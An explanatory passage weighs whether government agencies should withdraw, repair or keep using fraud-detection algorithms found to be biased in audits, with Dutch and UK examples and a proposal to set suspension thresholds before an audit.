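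Withdrawing a system is the safest response when an agency can't show that it works, because the system can't then select anyone else. Withdrawal doesn't compensate the people already selected, and the system's replacement may be no better. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose own errors were uneven. The Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, and the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that staff then had more manual work and received fewer alerts to possible misuse.

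Repairing a system makes more sense when the auditor has found a specific fault. The UK tax authority could keep matching travel records once it started checking payroll data before suspending child benefit. An agency still has to measure the results again after the repair, as Amsterdam did.

Continued use can also be reasonable if the agency can justify the remaining disparity under the test for indirect discrimination, but stating that a human makes the final decision does not justify it.

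Agencies could make all three choices less arbitrary by setting the conditions before an audit begins. For example, an agency could promise to suspend its model if random checks show that the model is more than 1.5 times as likely to flag honest people in one group as in another, unless the agency justifies the gap to an outside body within three months. The threshold would be a value judgment, but the agency would have to make it before knowing whether its system had failed.
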